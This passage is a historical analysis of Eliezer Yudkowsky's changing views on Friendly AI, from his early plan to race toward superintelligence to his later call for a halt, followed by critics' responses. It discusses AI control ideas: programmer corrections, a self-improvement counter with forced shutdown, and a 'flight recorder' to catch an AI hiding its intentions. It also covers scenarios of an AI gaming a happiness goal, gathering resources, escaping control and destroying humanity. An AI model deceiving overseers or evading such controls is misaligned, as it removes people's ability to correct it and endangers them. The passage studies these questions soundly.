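A single objection from the programmer is enough to overturn a strong belief that the action is Friendly, raising the chance that it is unFriendly from 10% to 9,000/9,009, or 99.9%. If the programmer approves, the chance that it is Friendly rises from 90% to 72,000/72,100, or about 99.86%. If the programmer says nothing, that chance still rises to about 95.2%, because these programmers are more likely to comment on bad actions than on good ones.

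Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to consult its programmers. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI has a 90% chance of choosing correctly if it asks them and a 50% chance if it does not. If the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, asking is better whenever the delay reduces the expected value by less than 0.4. He illustrated this with a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, from which the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of him. A badly designed AI would start at once, but a better one would check first, because it would reason that a ten-second delay matters much less than wrongly obliterating the American Midwest.

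The arithmetic works only if the AI believes that its programmers know what Friendliness is, and the programmers would have to tell it so themselves. Yudkowsky admitted that this was circular but did not think it fatal. He also warned that attaching probabilities to goals would not be enough, because the AI might come to value whatever signal adjusted them, and that signal would replace Friendliness as its real goal.

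The problem is harder once the AI can predict everything its programmers might say. Nothing they say then gives it new information, so their corrections have no effect. Yudkowsky called this point the Bayesian Boundary. To remain Friendly beyond it, the AI would have to understand why its programmers judge as they do, and treat its own design as the product of causes that might have gone wrong. It could then make the corrections they would have made for good reasons. This requires much more of the AI than the worked example does, because it must already be able to tell good reasons from bad ones.

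Yudkowsky hoped that any team that succeeded would arrive at the same Friendly AI, whatever its members' personal values. He thus kept part of his earlier belief that all sufficiently intelligent minds would discover the same morality, but he no longer relied on intelligence alone to make a mind act on that morality. He now thought a superhuman AI that was not Friendly would probably be "a total loss for humanity", even if its makers kept it in a basement with no internet connection.

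### Safety without delay

Yudkowsky thought an AI might go from improving itself to superintelligence within weeks or hours, so he designed a safeguard. A program would count the AI's improvements to itself. If 1,000 improvements were normal for a day, the AI would stop improving itself and call the programmers when it reached 50,000 without their approval. At 51,000 it would save its state and shut down, and at 51,050 a separate mechanism would force it to shut down. The counter could miss a small number of very large improvements, but it was easy to add, and he recommended it for every self-improving system. Lenat had run Eurisko with no such precaution, whereas the physicists who built the atomic bomb had calculated whether it might ignite the atmosphere.

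He also described a "flight recorder", a permanent record from which programmers could reconstruct any moment in the AI's thinking. If the AI had ever decided to hide its intentions, they could search for the moment it made that decision. He expected that only very well-funded projects could afford one, and did not think the Institute could at first.

Yudkowsky wanted any pause to be short, because a careful project that waited too long might lose to a careless one. He doubted that anyone could justify a permanent halt. His main reason for haste was now that better computers would let brute force replace some of the understanding needed to build an AI, but would make it no easier to make the AI Friendly. Waiting would increase the number of people who could build an AI without knowing how to make it safe. Eventually any good programmer might manage it, or someone might do it by accident.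 He concluded that the best time to create Friendly AI was shortly after computers first made AI possible.

Yudkowsky's old argument about nanotechnology also supported developing AI first. He thought that safe AI would do more to reduce the danger from nanotechnology than safe nanotechnology would do to reduce the danger from AI.

All this assumes that making the AI safe takes little extra work. Yudkowsky predicted that even a project in a great hurry would put at most a tenth as much programming effort into Friendliness as into the rest of the AI, so a careful team would be nearly as fast as a careless one. He based the figure on his own theory, with no completed project to check it against. If safety takes as much work as intelligence, a team in a race has to choose between them.

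Yudkowsky recognised one case in which a project that skipped Friendliness would finish first. With enough computing power, people could evolve AIs by automated trial and error instead of designing them, and Friendliness would then take up most of the programmers' time. He thought humanity might survive such a race with ten leading projects, "but not a hundred". Today's trained neural networks are closer to this case than to his hand-designed seed AI.

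Yudkowsky still opposed regulation because he expected legislators to choose appealing but unworkable rules, such as unbreakable Asimov Laws. He also doubted that any law could both guarantee a Friendly AI and let a court verify compliance. Joy had proposed that "we" relinquish dangerous research, but Yudkowsky objected that humanity was not united enough to be a "we". He argued that some countries would stop, computers would keep improving, and the first AI would come from a state or group that cared less about safety.

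He thought the wish to avoid all risk could lead people to accept a larger one. In his example, one policy has a 5% chance of avoiding all danger and a 95% chance of leading to a 90% risk of catastrophe. Another carries a 20% risk. The first policy's total risk is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, though it may feel safer. The example supports building AI quickly only if doing so is the 20% option, and he gave no evidence for that figure.

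He favoured a policy of "selective support", which meant choosing the technology one preferred and helping it along. The Institute supported Friendly AI, he wrote, "to accelerate it, both in absolute terms and relative to other important processes". He considered an AI safe enough to launch if the extra risk of using today's design instead of tomorrow's was small compared with the risk that nanotechnological war, biological war or an unFriendly AI would destroy the world in the meantime. That standard would allow someone sufficiently afraid of nanotechnology to launch a very dangerous AI.

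## Yudkowsky's rejection of the plan

In a series of posts in September 2008, Yudkowsky described how he had come to believe that his early plan would have killed everyone if it had worked. He published the posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog founded by Robin Hanson, and later moved them to LessWrong, a site he started in 2009. Most are also on the website Read the Sequences, in versions he revised for a book.

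The posts are the fullest account of the change, but he wrote them from memory, as lessons in reasoning. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he admitted that he could not bear to reread his old work and was unsure what order things had happened in, "let alone what year". His writing from 1996 to 2003 supports their outline but corrects some details.

### A new reason for the same haste

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, traced his first doubt to 1997 or 1998. Other enthusiasts were arguing that defence against nanotechnological weapons would be easy, perhaps with impregnable walls of diamond. He objected that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear bomb and that attack had beaten defence since 1945. He recalled that by the end of the argument he had noticed for the first time that all intelligent life from Earth could die out. He kept his plan to build AI at full speed without rethinking it,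 "but now, with a different reason", which was to have AI arrive before nanotechnology.

The record differs from Yudkowsky's account on two points. By December 1996 he already expected gray goo, and he still ranked AI last among the routes to the Singularity. But he is right that he wanted to speed up the Singularity before he had a deadline.

*That Tiny Note of Discord* describes Yudkowsky's next doubt, in 2000, as a small one. He believed he had shown that building a superintelligence was right if anything was right, and that nobody could therefore have a legitimate reason to fight over it. Then he realised that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning, which would give them a motive to back a rival project. Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, was presumably one of them, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money under false pretences.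 He began to work out a fallback morality that programmers could write into an AI. He started his paper on Friendly AI that September, which is consistent with this account.

According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Friendly AI was still only a contingency plan in 2001. The contingency plan let Yudkowsky concede a 10% and then a 20% chance that he had been wrong about morality, without facing one large mistake that would have forced him to start again. He still meant to start coding as soon as the Institute had the money.

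Yudkowsky later recalled being unsure in 2001 whether a superintelligence could really pursue a pointless goal. He was too hard on himself. In *Creating Friendly AI*, published that June, he had already classed most forms of unFriendly AI as threats that would make humanity extinct, but he still kept the strategy.

### Separating intelligence from goals

Yudkowsky wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that the decisive idea came from a science fiction story he was trying to write. In 2002 he had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which designs things without foresight. His story added a physical device that forced a chosen outcome without thinking or evolving. Comparing the three, he saw that each was an "optimization process", a process that steers the future into a small part of what is possible.

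An AI of this kind needs a model that predicts the outcome of each action and a utility function that ranks those outcomes. The two parts are separate, as Bostrom had in effect argued in 1998. An AI with the goal of curing diseases and one with the goal of making paperclips could use the same model.

This removed the foundation of Yudkowsky's old argument. He had thought of "should" as a force that any mind would feel once it understood what was right. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he traced the error to an unstated assumption that what people mean by "right" is the same as an argument that could compel every possible mind. He also found a flaw in the algebra that had let him ignore the possibility that life is meaningless. He had given every outcome in that case a value of zero, but the case would cancel out just as well if every outcome were worth 100, because only differences in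 value affect a choice. He had treated value as a substance the universe might contain, when it was a way of ranking outcomes.

Yudkowsky's 1997 design gave the AI no final goal, only the task of finding one. He now thought that, so far as the design was coherent enough to do anything, the AI would have kept gathering computers and energy, which are useful for almost any task, without ever finding a use for them. He thought it would have turned everything within its reach into "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use", killing humanity for the raw material.

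Yudkowsky missed this for six years, and in *My Best and Worst Mistake* he blamed his refusal to define intelligence. He had seen AI researchers define it as something like logical reasoning, build a crude theorem-prover and announce that they had succeeded. He still thought a premature definition would have been a mistake, but he had drawn firm conclusions from a word he could not define, and it was easy to let "intelligence" include wisdom and kindness. In a later mailing-list message, he added that people had told him too often that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of humans, and resisting it led him to the wrong conclusion about AIs.

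The separation of intelligence from goals is now one of the less disputed parts of Yudkowsky's case. When he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan, a sceptic about AI risk, to say which premises he denied, Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". But the separation shows only that a very intelligent AI could have terrible goals, not how likely that is.

### When he changed his mind

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dated his break with the plan to late 2002, while LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts the final step in 2003. A reader responded to the post with a message that Yudkowsky had written on 9 December 2002. In it, he wished someone would spend at least $100 million a year on enhancing human intelligence, but regretted that nobody would, while "Moore's Law goes on ticking". He was still thinking about a deadline but was now looking for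 other ways to meet it.

The change is clear by May 2003, when Yudkowsky debated Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. He told Hibbard that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that "the problem is people doing it by accident". He called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete" and agreed that it was alarming not to have a full specification.

Hibbard wanted AIs to learn to value human happiness, as shown in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could satisfy this goal by making vast numbers of microscopic mannequins. The design would seem to work until the AI had the power to replace people, so its makers would discover the mistake too late to correct it. A badly programmed traffic controller would be an easier problem, because the first accidents would reveal the fault.

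### The missing factor in the race

The decision rule in *The Plan to Singularity* counted every kind of Singularity as equally good. Let *q* be the chance that an AI's goals are good, given that it arrives before nanotechnological war. Suppose that a project that races has a 50% chance of finishing in time and a careful one has 30%. These numbers are invented. If a good AI is worth 1 and everything else 0, the two policies are worth

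racing = 0.5 × *q* (racing)

care = 0.3 × *q* (care)

Care is the better choice only if its *q* is more than 5/3 that of racing. If a rushed AI has a 10% chance of being good, a careful one needs more than about a 17% chance. If the rushed AI's chance is 60% or more, no amount of care can make up for the delay. In 1996 Yudkowsky had thought any sufficiently intelligent mind would be good. On that assumption *q* is roughly 1 for everyone, so racing was the better choice and his haste made sense.

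The sum still assigns no value to a world without AI. Let *s* be the chance that things turn out well if the project does not finish first. Racing is then worth 0.5*q* + 0.5*s*, and a policy of building nothing is worth *s*. Building nothing is better whenever *s* is greater than *q*, however fast the project is. In 2000 Yudkowsky believed that *s* was close to zero because he expected nanowar to destroy the world. Nanowar did not happen, and he lowered his estimate of *q* to nearly zero.

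Rivals complicate this, because abandoning one project does not stop the others. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who would co-found DeepMind two years later, made this point in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He expected making AI Friendly to take longer than building the first powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the broad abilities of a person. A group that insisted on solving safety first would therefore probably lose the race, and its work would not matter. He preferred to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI". He thought the chance that a careless rival's AI would happen to be good (*s* in the terms used here) was too low to rely on.

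Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, answered that there is no point in finishing sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. He thought safety was such a small target that a near miss would be as bad as any other miss. Carl Shulman accepted that cutting some precautions to beat a more reckless rival can be the right choice, but warned that people apply this argument in a biased way.

The dispute is about how *q* responds to effort. If each extra precaution raises *q* a little, a fairly careful team should race to beat a careless one. Yudkowsky believed instead that *q* stays near zero until somebody solves the whole problem, so a fairly careful team would gain nothing by winning. He wrote that he had not been "graded on a curve", meaning that even the best project in the field could be far below the standard needed to survive.

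Another commenter, Samantha Atkins, asked whether anyone could ever be certain enough to proceed. Yudkowsky said he did not require certainty. He wanted a precise statement of what Friendliness meant, and a mathematical proof that the AI had this property at the start, assuming its hardware worked. He also wanted a theory of what would happen when it modified itself. No AI developer has produced anything of the kind for a system as capable as today's.

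### From careful building to a halt

Yudkowsky stopped favouring haste around 2003, but he still intended to build the AI for years afterwards. He also still saw a race, now against other people building AI. In the message about his early mistake, he wrote that someone had to build a Friendly AI before someone else "hacks together a self-improving thing". According to Timelines, the Institute changed its stated purpose in 2007 to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI, and in 2008 it gave a grant to found OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with AI friendliness on its own, and summed up the organisation's mission as "just go do it".

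Yudkowsky also kept his distrust of government. In May 2003 he challenged Hibbard to describe one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He said no supporter of regulation had ever done so. Hibbard replied that his argument was based on the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation. In 2008 Yudkowsky still thought his early doubts about governments were largely right, though by then he had lost much of his faith in science and private industry too.

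Twenty years after the challenge, Yudkowsky proposed a regulation of his own in a 2023 article in *Time*. He called for governments to shut down the large computing clusters that train AI, cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and track sales of the chips. The limits would apply worldwide, including to armed forces. He also argued that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs, a reversal of his position in 2000, when he had been willing to risk a dangerous AI to avoid a war.

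This proposal originated in Yudkowsky's debate with Hibbard, where he repeated his warning about people building AI by brute force. Hibbard had predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers owned by wealthy organisations. The warning and the prediction both turned out to be largely right, and together they make a ban easier to imagine, because inspectors can find a giant data centre.

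In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the institute Yudkowsky founded, argue that training rewards useful behaviour but does not let developers choose what an AI will want once it is powerful enough to act freely. They compare this with evolution, which shaped people to seek energy-rich food, yet people now make calorie-free sweeteners. They call for an international treaty to halt work on superintelligence and limit unmonitored computing power to as little as eight of the best chips of 2024.

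Yudkowsky still expects AI to improve itself far beyond human ability, and he still expects a single event to settle humanity's future, but he no longer expects the outcome to be good. He explained why a single event would be decisive on his website in the 2000s, on a page that also declared everything he had written up to 2002 obsolete. He argued that an AI able to rewrite itself would tend to keep the goals it started with, so the first such AI may settle the future permanently.

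### Critics of the premises he kept

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that people who want to accelerate AGI and people who fear it belong to the same movement. They trace both camps to overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, Extropianism and Singularitarianism. In their view, both camps treat AGI as a route to utopia or extinction and neglect the harm that AI companies already do. They add that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and recommend building AI for specific, well-defined tasks. *The AI Con* (2025), by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, and *More Everything Forever* (2025), by Adam Becker, also treat the hopes and fears about AGI as products of the same speculation.

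Yudkowsky's history supports the claim about ancestry, since he moved from one camp to the other and changed only a few of his beliefs. But the premise the camps share can still be true, and they draw opposite policies from it. Gebru and Torres recommend against building AGI, which is close to what Yudkowsky now wants. Their criticism is stronger on politics. In 2003 Yudkowsky told Hibbard that there was "nothing to fight over", because anyone who tried to build an AI to serve a company or an army would only destroy the world. That is true only if such an AI is sure to escape control. If its owners can control it, even for a few years, it matters a great deal who they are.

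Other critics accept that AI could be dangerous but question how the danger would arise. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one project could suddenly leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected progress to come from many separate improvements that spread between firms. If he is right, no single AI will determine the outcome, and people can learn from failures. People use AI to build its successors, which supports the idea of self-improvement but does not show that one system will pull far ahead.

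In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Ben Goertzel complained that he had found no clear argument that AGI built without a solution to Friendliness would almost certainly end humanity. He knew the case well, having directed the Institute's research and led its work on OpenCog. He objected to the step from "could have terrible goals" to "almost certainly will". Yudkowsky bases that step on the claim that only a small fraction of possible goals would be good for humanity. Today's AIs learn from human writing, which might bring them closer to human values than a random choice of goals would. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that learning to predict what people write is different from coming to want what people want. No experiment has settled what a much more capable AI would do.

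Yudkowsky's record is a good reason not to take his confident estimate on trust, since he was also very sure about nanotechnology. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* questioned how much weight people should give to his predictions, though its author later wrote that he should have either dropped the paper's overall claim or defended it more explicitly. Yudkowsky's past errors do not weaken the argument about goals.

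### Did the warnings speed AI up?

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took AGI seriously, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He suggested Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

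The Institute's donors and conferences connected it to DeepMind. Timelines records that the investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of donations to the Institute in the winter of 2005–06 and joined its board of advisers in February 2006. The Institute held its first Singularity Summit that May. Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke at the 2010 summit in San Francisco and used the event to meet Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first major investors. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI the following year, partly as a counterweight to Google.

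Altman's "more than anyone else" is hard to defend, and he had an interest in presenting a prominent critic as an ally. The researchers who made neural networks work did not need Yudkowsky to convince them that AI was important, and faster chips would have arrived without him. DeepMind might have found another investor. Yudkowsky also objected to the result, writing in 2021 that the launch of OpenAI had badly damaged humanity's chances of survival by turning the problem into a contest over who would control the AI.

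Still, the timing is awkward for him, because most of this happened after he had stopped trying to accelerate the Singularity. To persuade people that superhuman AI was dangerous, he first had to persuade them that it was possible and would be enormously powerful. Some of them concluded, as Legg did, that since somebody was going to build it, the safest course was to build it first.
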